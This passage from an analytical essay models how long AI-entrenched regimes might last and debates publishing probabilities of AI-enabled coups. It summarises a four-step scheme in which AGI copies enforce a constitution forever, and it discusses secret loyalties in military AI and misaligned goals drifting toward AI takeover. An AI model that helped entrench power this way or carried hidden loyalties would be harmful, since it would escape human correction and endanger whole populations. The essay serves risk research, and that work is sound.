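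Forecasters are usually unsure which exit rate applies. Suppose someone gives a 90 per cent chance to an exit rate of 2 per cent a year and a 10 per cent chance to a rate of 0.01 per cent. Their probability that the regime lasts a millennium should be about 9 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the very low rate. Changing the rate for ordinary regimes from 2 per cent to 1 or 5 would make no visible difference. Cutting the chance of the very low rate from 10 per cent to 1 would lower the answer to about 0.9 per cent.

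The forecaster should give a regime a 9 per cent chance of lasting a millennium. Averaging the two exit rates before calculating survival would give a rate of about 1.8 per cent a year, and wrongly put that chance at roughly 1 in 80 million. The same forecaster should give the regime a 22 per cent chance of lasting a century, and more than half of that comes from the ordinary exit rate of 2 per cent a year. Knowledge of past regimes therefore still helps with a forecast for this century, but is almost no help with one for the next thousand years.

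Published estimates contain unstated judgments about reversibility. Caplan's 25 per cent for lasting totalitarianism under a single world state requires an exit rate no higher than about 0.14 per cent a year, even if such a state were certain to turn totalitarian immediately. Clare's 5 per cent for success covers regimes that last centuries, millennia or for ever. If the exit rate is constant, a 5 per cent chance of lasting a century implies a rate of about 3 per cent a year, and the same chance of lasting a millennium implies about 0.3 per cent.

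### From one regime to a share of countries

Countries can lose their freedom and regain it many times. In a simple two-state model, every country is either free or under a dictatorship. Each year a fixed fraction of free countries become dictatorships (the entry rate) and a fixed fraction of dictatorships become free (the exit rate). The share of dictatorships stops changing when the numbers moving each way are equal, which happens at

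share = entry / (entry + exit).

Suppose all countries start out free and the entry rate is 0.1 per cent a year.

| Share of countries under dictatorship | Exit rate 2% | Exit rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| After 100 years | 4% | 9% |
| After 1,000 years | 5% | 61% |
| In the long run | 5% | 91% |

The two exit rates lead to fairly similar worlds after a century, so a forecaster could correctly predict every coup and recovery until 2126 and still not know which long-run outcome to expect.

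The same formula, with an entry rate of 0.2 per cent and an exit rate of 5.7 per cent, gave the estimate from Przeworski and Limongi's data that about 96 per cent of wealthy countries would eventually be democracies. If AI lowered the exit rate to 0.01 per cent and changed nothing else, the share would eventually fall to only about 5 per cent, although it would take around 330 years to get halfway there.

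Both rates depend on what people count. Kaufman (2025) points out that studies of democratic collapse leave out a much larger number of backsliding episodes that don't end in collapse. Including them would raise the entry rate, but also the exit rate, because many of these countries recover. If both rates doubled, the long-run share would stay the same.

When a dictatorship falls, another may replace it. If 5 per cent of dictatorships fall each year but four out of five of those are replaced by another dictatorship, only 1 per cent of countries under dictatorship leave it each year.

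If dictatorships never ended, every country in the model would eventually become one, however rare coups were. This is a strong reason to worry about permanence, but it assumes that the entry rate never reaches zero. Davidson thinks coups might become impossible once AI systems maintain a balance of power. Suppose that each year the world has a 0.1 per cent chance of falling under a permanent dictatorship and a 0.4 per cent chance of settling into a permanently free order. The eventual chance of dictatorship is then 20 per cent rather than 100 per cent.

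### How often countries recover

Political scientists have measured how often countries recover from a decline in democracy. The forum post *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* cites a V-Dem finding that countries reversed 73 per cent of autocratization episodes since the mid-1990s. Its author originally wrote nearly the opposite, that 70 per cent of cases ended in full autocratization, and later admitted to taking that figure from someone described as an expert without checking it.

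The 73 per cent figure appears in a journal article by V-Dem researchers, *When autocratization is reversed: episodes of U-Turns since 1900*. An earlier working paper, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues' *When Autocratization is Reversed* (2024), explains the method, which counts a decline as reversed if a rise large enough to qualify as democratization on V-Dem's electoral index begins within five years of the decline's end. By this rule, countries reversed 32 of the 46 declines that had ended since the mid-1990s (70 per cent), compared with 66 of 158 (42 per cent) between 1900 and 1994.

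The recent percentage leaves out 40 declines that were still unresolved at the end of 2022. If none of those countries recovered, the share would fall from 70 to 37 per cent. The rules also make the early results look too good, because recoveries enter the statistics sooner than failures to recover. A decline usually counts as finished as soon as a country starts to recover strongly, but only after five years if the country just stops getting worse.

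A reversal does not always mean a return to democracy. In Argentina, a coup in 1930 cut the electoral score from 0.5 to 0.11. By 1933 the score had risen to 0.28, which counts as a reversal, although elections were still far from free and fair. Such partial recoveries are rare. Nord and colleagues found that the country regained or exceeded its earlier score in 93 per cent of reversals. But that earlier score could be low, since about two-thirds of reversals before the mid-1990s began in countries that were already autocracies.

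A narrower figure is more useful for someone worried about the end of democracy. Over the last 30 years, 54 per cent of democracies that broke down recovered in this way, according to a V-Dem policy brief.

Not all of the remaining 46 per cent became lasting dictatorships. Argentina's military government of 1976 to 1983 doesn't count as reversed in the working paper, because six years passed between the end of the decline and the start of the recovery. Nord and colleagues describe the regimes of Marcos in the Philippines and Pinochet in Chile as durable, yet both eventually fell. So the forum post's statement that about 30 per cent of recent episodes lead to "stable authoritarian regimes" is not an estimate of entrenchment.

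These data are mostly about young regimes, since the average reversal begins around five years after the decline does. Weak regimes fall early, so those that survive a decade or two probably have a lower exit rate. 80,000 Hours gives the Khmer Rouge four years in power, the Nazis twelve, and the Kim dynasty in North Korea 76 as of when the profile was written. The Soviet communists governed for about 74. Three of these four regimes fell in a combined 166 years of rule, or 1.8 per cent a year. Four hand-picked regimes can't establish a rate, but they show that 2 per cent is a reasonable guess for totalitarian regimes without advanced AI.

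### What has ended regimes, and what AI might change

80,000 Hours attributes the fall of past totalitarian regimes to external competition, internal resistance and failed succession. AI could weaken each of these threats, some more than others.

*External competition.* Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy, Imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. V-Dem's data show the same effect more widely, as many of the reversals of the 1940s took place in countries that Nazi Germany and its allies had occupied. Foreign powers can also keep dictators in office. Nord and colleagues suggest that reversals were less common during the Cold War partly because authoritarian rulers could find support abroad.

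A state with a large enough lead in AI might conquer its rivals or frighten them into obedience. 80,000 Hours cites the Gulf War as a precedent for how much technology can matter, because American precision weapons and computing power proved overwhelming. But a dictator may not need to conquer anyone to stay in power. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes a world where defence is so much easier than attack that even weak states can hold their territory indefinitely. Dictatorships and democracies would then both be safe from foreign armies.

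Either situation might be temporary. MacAskill acknowledges that castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways round them. A lead in AI would shrink if other countries stole or copied the technology.

*Internal resistance.* Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire, and lie detection could expose a conspiracy before it grew. MacAskill expects most beings created after AGI to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks parents or governments might eventually be able to choose children's preferences too. A ruler whose subjects were all designed to approve of him wouldn't need to spy on them or enforce obedience, so his regime might not count as totalitarian under Clare's definition.

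Some new technologies help a regime's opponents, such as encryption that hides messages from the police. Resistance could also come from within the ruling group. 80,000 Hours observes that extreme concentration of power is against the interests of most people who hold power, since they might lose out to their rivals. Surveillance can keep a population quiet without stopping the few people at the top from plotting against one another, especially if several of them can give orders to the AI systems.

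*Failed succession.* A regime may liberalise or collapse after its leader dies or steps down. The Soviet Union fell apart a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Past attempts to postpone succession by extending a leader's life have gone badly. Nursultan Nazarbayev, who ruled Kazakhstan for nearly three decades, spent millions of dollars of state money on life extension, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink.

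Advanced AI might extend a dictator's life through better medicine, or let his policies outlive him. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, and thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. But the copies might not trust one another, since Stalin had many of his closest colleagues killed. A ruler might also change his mind over a very long life, or choose to give up power.

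A regime's yearly chance of falling is roughly the sum of the chances from these three dangers, so removing only some of them does little to help it last for very long periods. Suppose a regime has a 2 per cent chance of falling each year, made up of 0.8 points from foreign enemies, 0.7 from resistance at home and 0.5 from succession (an invented split). If AI removed the first two dangers, the regime would still have a 0.5 per cent chance of falling each year and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a millennium. If AI reduced all three to 0.01 per cent each, the chance of lasting a millennium would be 74 per cent. Permanent rule requires protection against every serious danger, including any that nobody has thought of.

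### What "AGI and Lock-in" claims

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman wrote the most detailed argument that such protection is possible, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argue that institutions run by AGI could keep pursuing the same values or goals indefinitely. MacAskill summarises the argument with the example of a hegemon, a single country, company or alliance that dominates the world, which wants its constitution to last for ever. It could proceed as follows:

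1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give this AGI the power to enforce it, either by letting it run the country or by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making robots that don't.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack destroys all of them.
4. Reload the original whenever doubts arise, and use it to check that later versions, which learn and change as they work, still have the same goals.

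Human institutions can't do the last step. MacAskill compares it to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the United States Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Error-correcting software can also copy an AI's goals exactly, whereas a dynasty depends on heirs who may not share the ruler's goals.

The argument covers only feasibility, the first of Clare's three factors. Somebody still has to try, and has to gain enough power to succeed. Developers also have to know how to give an AGI a precise goal. This is the alignment problem, which Carlsmith treats as possibly very hard in his third premise. If developers get the goal slightly wrong, the institution will preserve the mistake, and the result may be closer to AI takeover than to human rule. The AGI will also have to apply its constitution to situations that the people who wrote it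 never imagined, and even a perfect copy of the original AGI may interpret the text in a way they would have hated.

Someone could therefore be 95 per cent sure that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are right about feasibility and still think permanent dictatorship has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The same method could also protect a constitution that limits power. Two rival countries, for example, could build their armies to enforce a treaty that neither could break. We can't infer from feasibility alone whether dictators or their opponents would use the technology first.

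The paper's definition of lock-in makes its conclusions harder to use in a forecast of permanent rule. It counts a feature of the world as locked in when uncertainty about how that feature will turn out in the long run shrinks a great deal. This does not require any ruler to stay in power or any institution to stay the same. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, the system of government could change many times afterwards, but the long-run possibilities might be much narrower. *What is lock in*, a forum post that collects definitions, includes another on which a property is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Two forecasters using different definitions could agree about everything that will happen and still disagree about the probability of "lock-in".

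### Exit rates that fall over time

Critics of longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a major moral priority, often argue that the effects of today's actions will fade. Every empire and ideology so far has changed or disappeared, so future ones presumably will too. MacAskill replies that past change doesn't guarantee future change, just as a ball on a roulette wheel moves unpredictably for a while but always ends up in a slot. He thinks death, new inventions and foreign rivals have kept societies changing, and that technology might put an end to all three.

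He also argues that a regime doesn't need to be permanent from the start. Suppose the leaders of a world government are very likely to stay in power for 10 years, and use that time to make another 20 very likely. They use those 20 years to prepare for the next 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the speed a rocket needs to leave the Earth for good.

Suppose leaders have a 90 per cent chance of surviving each stage of their rule, and that the first stage lasts a decade and each later one is twice as long as the one before. Their chance of surviving seven stages, which together last more than a millennium, is 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent. If they instead faced a 10 per cent risk of losing power every decade, their chance of lasting as long would be less than 2 in a million. If the stages doubled in length and the risk also halved at each stage, from 10 per cent to 5,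 then 2.5 and so on, they would have an 81 per cent chance of ruling for ever.

These results depend on the assumption that leaders can keep doubling the length of their security. MacAskill's historical examples show that rulers often try to entrench themselves, but some also show how such attempts fail. Mary I of England burned Protestants and made everyone attend Catholic Mass, but within a few years Elizabeth I had outlawed the Mass. Pol Pot told his followers to purify the party and the army, and his regime fell soon afterwards. But the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, led to their disappearance from Europe by 1350. Earlier rulers' failures are poor evidence about rulers with AGI if they happened for lack of technology, but much better evidence if they happened because people who hold power tend to quarrel and make mistakes.

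Faster technological change could make a regime easier or harder to remove. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, while elections and other human institutions kept to roughly their old schedules. New inventions that used to threaten a regime once in fifty years might threaten it every five. The rate at which regimes lose power could therefore be unusually high during the transition, and fall only after most of the important inventions had been made. But voters would get only two or three chances to remove a government during that decade, and each might come too late to affect what happened next.

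The economist Robin Hanson agreed with most of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, but objected in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that its discussion of lock-in mixes up separate things. A forecast should at least distinguish a lasting regime from lasting values, because a ruler may stay in power while his values change, and his values may outlive his regime. MacAskill says in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that he cares much more about whether values persist than about whether a particular regime does. Lock-in could also happen without a dictator. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have achieved escape velocity for some of their liberal values, since those have lasted in recognisable form for over 250 years.

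MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen, and his one overall number is hard to turn into a probability of permanent rule. He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. He expects most of the fall to come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover, including dictatorship but also the settlement of space, very long lives and the design of new beings. A fall of a third could reflect a one-in-three chance that this century settles everything, or a certainty that it settles only some things.

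### Why nobody could confirm permanence

However long a regime has survived, it could still fall later, so survival never proves that it is permanent. If a regime has lasted a century, the rule of three (three divided by the number of years without an event) puts the 95 per cent upper bound on its annual chance of falling at about 3 per cent. At that rate, its chance of lasting another thousand years is around 1 in 10 trillion. If the annual chance is zero, the regime is certain to last. A century of survival is compatible with both rates. Ruling out an annual chance of 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 years without a fall, and even then the true chance could be smaller still without being zero.

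Long survival does provide some evidence that a regime's exit rate is low. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance to an annual exit rate of 0.01 per cent and a 90 per cent chance to a rate of 2 per cent. If the regime survives a century, the forecaster should raise the chance of the lower rate to 45 per cent, and after two centuries to 86 per cent. But these figures depend on the original 10 per cent, which the forecaster chose by judgment before the regime existed.

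Even a starting point as apparently neutral as Laplace's rule can dominate the result. The rule gives a regime that has lasted *n* years a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) of lasting *m* more. For the Kim dynasty after 76 years, the chance of another millennium is then about 7 per cent. Assuming a constant exit rate of 2 per cent a year instead makes that chance roughly 40 million times lower. The rule's estimate is also too high here, because the Kim dynasty stands out among many dictatorships for having survived.

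One way to avoid waiting is to define permanence by whether any realistic means of recovery remains, as Sienicki and Sienicki do. A judge could in principle apply that test the day after a coup. But deciding whether a means of recovery is realistic requires judging how likely it is to work over the coming centuries, which amounts to estimating the exit rate. Sienicki and Sienicki don't give a probability for any of their outcomes.

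People who agree about the chance of a coup can disagree a thousandfold about entrenchment because they judge reversibility differently. Two forecasters might both accept Davidson's 10 per cent for an AI-enabled coup in the United States within 30 years, and agree that the new regime's exit rate would be either 2 per cent or 0.01 per cent. One could still give the lower rate a chance of 1 in 10 while the other gives it 1 in 10,000.

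| | Forecaster who says 1 in 10 | Forecaster who says 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Coup within 30 years | 10% | 10% |
| Regime survives its first 30 years, if there is a coup | 59% | 55% |
| Coup, and the regime lasts a millennium | 0.9% | 0.0009% |

No scoring system could show during their lifetimes which of these two forecasters is more accurate, because they make the same prediction about the coup and almost the same prediction about the thirty years after it. To settle their disagreement sooner, they would have to argue about mechanisms, such as whether an AI system could keep a dictator's goals intact through centuries of repairs and upgrades, and whether the people around him would let him install it.

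## Is a rough number better than none?

The October 2025 forum post *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* led to an argument about whether its numbers were worth publishing. A former top trader on Manifold told the author that using such flawed markets to suggest real odds was "very misleading". The author admitted to not really knowing which biases the trader meant, but replied that the numbers seemed "better than nothing" because hardly any other public forecasts gave numbers. Researchers who study AI-enabled power concentration face the same choice, and much of their work contains no probabilities.

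### Why some researchers give no number

80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but describes its probability only as "high enough to be very concerning". The organisation doesn't object to rough numbers in general, since it published Clare's estimate of 0.3 per cent for stable totalitarianism.

The field is very new. 80,000 Hours calls its profile exploratory and knows of only a few dozen people working on the risk, with even fewer doing so full time. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar says she wishes people better understood how much power grabs matter compared with slower economic pressures. Until they do, anyone estimating the total risk would be adding up parts of unknown size.

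People who write about the risk also fear making it worse. 80,000 Hours warns that publicity could give ambitious people ideas, or lead people to try to seize power because they think everyone else is about to. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that researchers shouldn't publish a detailed new handbook for staging a coup with AI. She also worried that careless writing could make the subject a left-wing or right-wing cause, when prevention probably needs a very broad coalition. She first wrote a profile of AI-enabled coups, then broadened it to power concentration, partly because she had come to care more about other routes to it and partly because the duller title was less likely to start an argument.

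Hadshar and 80,000 Hours give these as reasons to choose topics and words carefully. Neither says they are why the profile gives no probability, so that is an inference. It is more convincing for the worry about a scramble, which a high percentage might well encourage, than for the worry about helping plotters, who would learn far more from the profile's account of secret loyalties than from a percentage. Davidson, by contrast, has sought publicity. He introduced the Forethought report by urging readers in AI companies and governments to act on the danger, and he has given a number, though a "very made up" one.

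Other people have numbers but keep them private. The October post mentions well-informed acquaintances whose estimates were close to the market prices but couldn't be shared. Such private agreement is weak evidence, since nobody else can check what event the acquaintances had in mind or whether they had looked at the same markets.

Some researchers on related topics do publish estimates. David Duvenaud, who studies gradual disempowerment, puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of their interview. Doom here means the destruction of much of what humanity values, so the figure isn't an estimate of the chance that a few humans end up in charge.

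### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a general case against relying on such numbers. They were writing about human extinction from AI. They object to governments using forecasts of it, though not to companies using them or to forecasting as an academic exercise. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, they argue, and a forecaster's hunch isn't one. They consider three ways a forecaster might supply something better.

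Inductive forecasts rely on past cases, as when an insurer predicts accidents from the records of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction from AI has no useful reference class, or set of similar past cases. People have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Deduction works from a reliable model. For asteroids, scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how much rarer impacts become as size increases, so they can estimate how often a very large asteroid should hit. They can also calculate how large an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government.

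That leaves subjective judgment, which a forecaster can defend only by pointing to a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor show how little one can learn from such a record about a forecaster's accuracy on rare events. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same, except that he reports 1 per cent for anything less likely than that, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster would score better under the logarithmic scoring rule, and around a trillion under the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome.

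The published numbers may be too high because of who produces them. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. The same selection probably affects the few dozen people who work on AI-enabled power concentration.

### Does the argument apply to power concentration?

The objection to induction is weaker for coups than for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves place geopolitical events somewhere between car accidents and AI extinction, and political scientists have hundreds of coups to count. But the starting figures from those counts range from 0.002 to 52 per cent over thirty years, and all of them come from plots that needed human soldiers. Similarly, the blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend fitted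 to deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but would describe current AI rather than the future systems people fear.

The tail-risk problem gets worse as the probability gets smaller. By Narayanan and Kapoor's formula, the number of forecasts needed under the logarithmic rule to catch a forecaster who never goes below a given probability grows with the fourth power of one over that probability. A forecaster who never went below 10 per cent, Davidson's figure, could be caught after around ten thousand forecasts, but one who never went below Clare's 0.3 per cent could go undetected for more than ten billion. So a track record on ordinary political questions could in principle help someone judge a forecaster of coups, but it is useless for small probabilities of permanent rule.

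In other respects the argument is stronger for power concentration than for extinction. Publishing a forecast may lead plotters, and the people trying to stop them, to change their plans, whereas publishing an asteroid's orbit doesn't change its course. Power concentration is also harder to define than extinction, so a forecasting question has to replace it with a narrower test. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question tested only graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast for that reason, and for the same reason thought it meant little for policy.

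Justifying a policy to the public would be harder too. Voters of every party can accept an estimate of asteroid risk. If a law rested on an estimated 10 per cent chance that the president would seize power, the president's supporters would probably reject the estimate however it was produced.

### What people gain by stating a number

Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, replied to the essay in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She first argued that words hide disagreement, citing an exercise in which 23 NATO officers interpreted the same expressions of likelihood very differently. "High enough to be very concerning" is at least as open to interpretation. One reader might take it to mean 1 per cent and another 40 per cent, and both could agree with 80,000 Hours without noticing that they disagreed with each other.

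Numbers don't remove this problem completely. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would have called her an optimist only if her figure had been about a thousand times lower. But because she gave a figure, her listeners knew what probability she meant by "optimist".

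Hickman also argued that critics of probabilities rely on them anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she asked by how much. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor had already partly answered this by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That rule is reasonable for governments, but it applies much less to 80,000 Hours, which mostly asks people to keep the risk in mind or, if they are well placed, to work on it.

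Calling a risk a priority often implies only a minimum probability. Hadshar told Qureshi that AI-enabled power concentration is so neglected compared with extinction from AI that work on it could be competitive even if the problem were a hundredth as important. By that reasoning, if someone gives extinction a 3 per cent chance and considers the two outcomes equally bad, power concentration needs a probability of only about 0.03 per cent to deserve attention. Her ranking is therefore compatible with almost any estimate in circulation. A commenter under her forum post, whose team at the grant-maker Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy) funds people entering the field, called the risk "equal or greater" than that of AI takeover. "Risk" here may include how bad the outcome would be as well as how likely it is.

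Finally, people can correct a number when they learn something new. Hickman's example is a Metaculus question, published on 11 December 2021, about whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecast was 34 per cent on 15 December, 45 per cent on 28 January and 70 per cent on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Over the same weeks, news outlets and politicians variously called an invasion unlikely, possible and out of the question, and those statements were hard to combine into one view.

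But Ukraine was a favourable case, with a short deadline, an outcome that was easy to recognise and fresh evidence every week. Few people changed their minds during the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Forecasting AI-enabled coups seems closer to that tournament than to the Ukraine question.

Readers can still correct the reasoning behind a number, as they did when they objected to Clare's first estimate. They can check Hickman's reply in the same way. She imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the American power grid for a day at 1 per cent. If the attack happens, the sceptic raises the existential risk to one in a thousand. Hickman calls this a tenfold update, but it is a thousandfold one, and it breaks the rules of probability. Learning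 that a 1 per cent event has happened can multiply the probability of anything else by at most 100, so the sceptic couldn't consistently go above one in ten thousand. Readers couldn't have found this mistake if Hickman had written only that the sceptic became "somewhat more worried".

Another reply, Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accused the essay of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how people should revise their degrees of belief. That seems unfair, because Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They doubt only that these particular estimates are good enough to base policy on.

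### Forecasts that change what people do

Social scientists call a forecast reflexive if publishing it changes the behaviour it predicts. Publishing a forecast of power concentration could make that outcome either less or more likely. 80,000 Hours thinks people are more likely to avoid power concentration if they know about it, but also fears that talk of power grabs could provoke one.

Publishing a forecast can change the risk it describes, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the chance of a coup is 20 per cent if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts precautions that lower the chance by half a point. A forecaster who publishes 20 per cent brings the risk down to 10 per cent and will look alarmist. The only forecast that stays accurate after publication is about 13.3 per cent. Now suppose the chance starts at 5 per cent and each published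 point raises it by half a point, because rivals start to fear one another. Publishing a forecast of 10 per cent would then double the risk to 10 per cent, which would make the forecast accurate.

A single number also doesn't show how much preventive effort the forecaster assumed. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of astronomers finding an asteroid heading for Earth. People would probably try to deflect it. If forecasters assumed this would succeed, they might put the risk of impact close to zero, yet it would be absurd to conclude that nobody needed to do anything. Forecasters can solve this for asteroids by estimating the risk without any human response. The reader doubted that this would work for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development, so there is no natural "no precautions" baseline.

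Coups have the same problem, since courts, officers and journalists were resisting them long before AI. Clare's 0.3 per cent estimate already assumes a good deal of resistance, so it can't show how much that resistance lowers the risk. To choose a policy, a government needs two estimates of the risk, one with the policy and one without it.

### What a decision-maker could use instead

More careful methods take more work and are harder to follow. *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* describes an exchange in which the risk researcher Seth Baum argued that there is a trade-off between rigour and accessibility. His critics accepted this but thought researchers could easily improve both.

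A range is the simplest alternative to a single number. A range of 1 to 20 per cent is enough for a government that would do the same thing at both ends. Otherwise, the government also needs to know how likely the different parts of the range are. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calculated a best estimate of 1.6 per cent for catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but preferred to show the whole distribution because he thinks averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

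When a government must make a decision today and can't revise it, usually only the average risk matters. The distribution also matters if the government could learn more before deciding. Suppose it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the risk of a coup is 0.1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it is 30 per cent, which gives an average of about 3 per cent. It could gain a great deal by finding out which figure is right, whereas a government certain that the risk was 3 per cent would gain nothing from studying the level of risk further.

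An imprecise probability represents someone's belief as a set of probabilities, such as everything from 1 to 20 per cent, without treating any part of the set as more likely than another. One action is then clearly better than another only if it is better at every probability in the set. This avoids false precision, but it does not identify the better action in many of the cases people argue about. A decision-maker can add a rule, such as preparing for the highest probability in the set, but then a single alarming estimate may determine the decision.

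Conditional estimates show a decision-maker what to watch for. Hickman cites the nuclear-policy analyst James Acton, who asked how the risk of nuclear war would change if Ukraine tried to retake Crimea. In a comment written with a colleague (*All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*), Jhrosenberg concedes that there are almost no statistics on nuclear war, but argues that breaking the problem into pieces makes it more like a risk people can measure. An army could ask a question like Acton's about a plan to replace half its soldiers with AI systems that obey the head of state.

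The October forum post asked its readers at what probability of authoritarian capture they would want more effort to prevent it. This is a break-even probability, the point at which an action's expected benefit equals its cost:

break-even probability = cost / (harm × share of the risk removed)

Suppose a government values the harm of an AI-enabled coup at $5 trillion and is considering three measures for the next ten years. All the figures are invented.

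| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit military AI for secret loyalties | $2 billion | 20% | 0.2% |
| Keep enough human soldiers to resist a coup | $100 billion | 20% | 10% |
| Halt the development of advanced AI | $1 trillion | 50% | 40% |

Two advisers who put the chance of a coup at 1 and 8 per cent can agree to pay for the audits and reject the other two measures. They need a better estimate only if one of them might move above 10 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, meaning measures that break even at a probability near zero. Audits may come close to that, because 80,000 Hours expects them to reduce the risk of AI takeover as well. If that benefit were worth $1.5 billion, the audits would break even at a coup probability of 0.05 per cent.

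The method still requires a guess about how well a measure works. Hadshar warned that some interventions merely move the danger from one group to another. Audits for secret loyalties, for example, might stop a company from staging a coup but also weaken companies as a check on an abusive government. If company coups and executive coups are equally likely, and the audits cut the risk of the first by 20 per cent but raise the risk of the second by 10 per cent, they remove only 5 per cent of the total risk, and the break-even probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8 per cent. If they raised the risk of executive coups by 20 per cent, the total risk wouldn't change, and the audits wouldn't be worth buying at any probability.

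The value placed on the harm can matter even more. Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God worthwhile however unlikely it is that God exists. People can reason the same way about permanent rule, because the harm can grow with every future generation they count. If the government valued the harm from a coup at a thousand times as much, $5 quadrillion, halting AI development would be worthwhile at a probability of 0.04 per cent. The policy would then depend on whether the government put the chance at 0.01 or 1 per cent.
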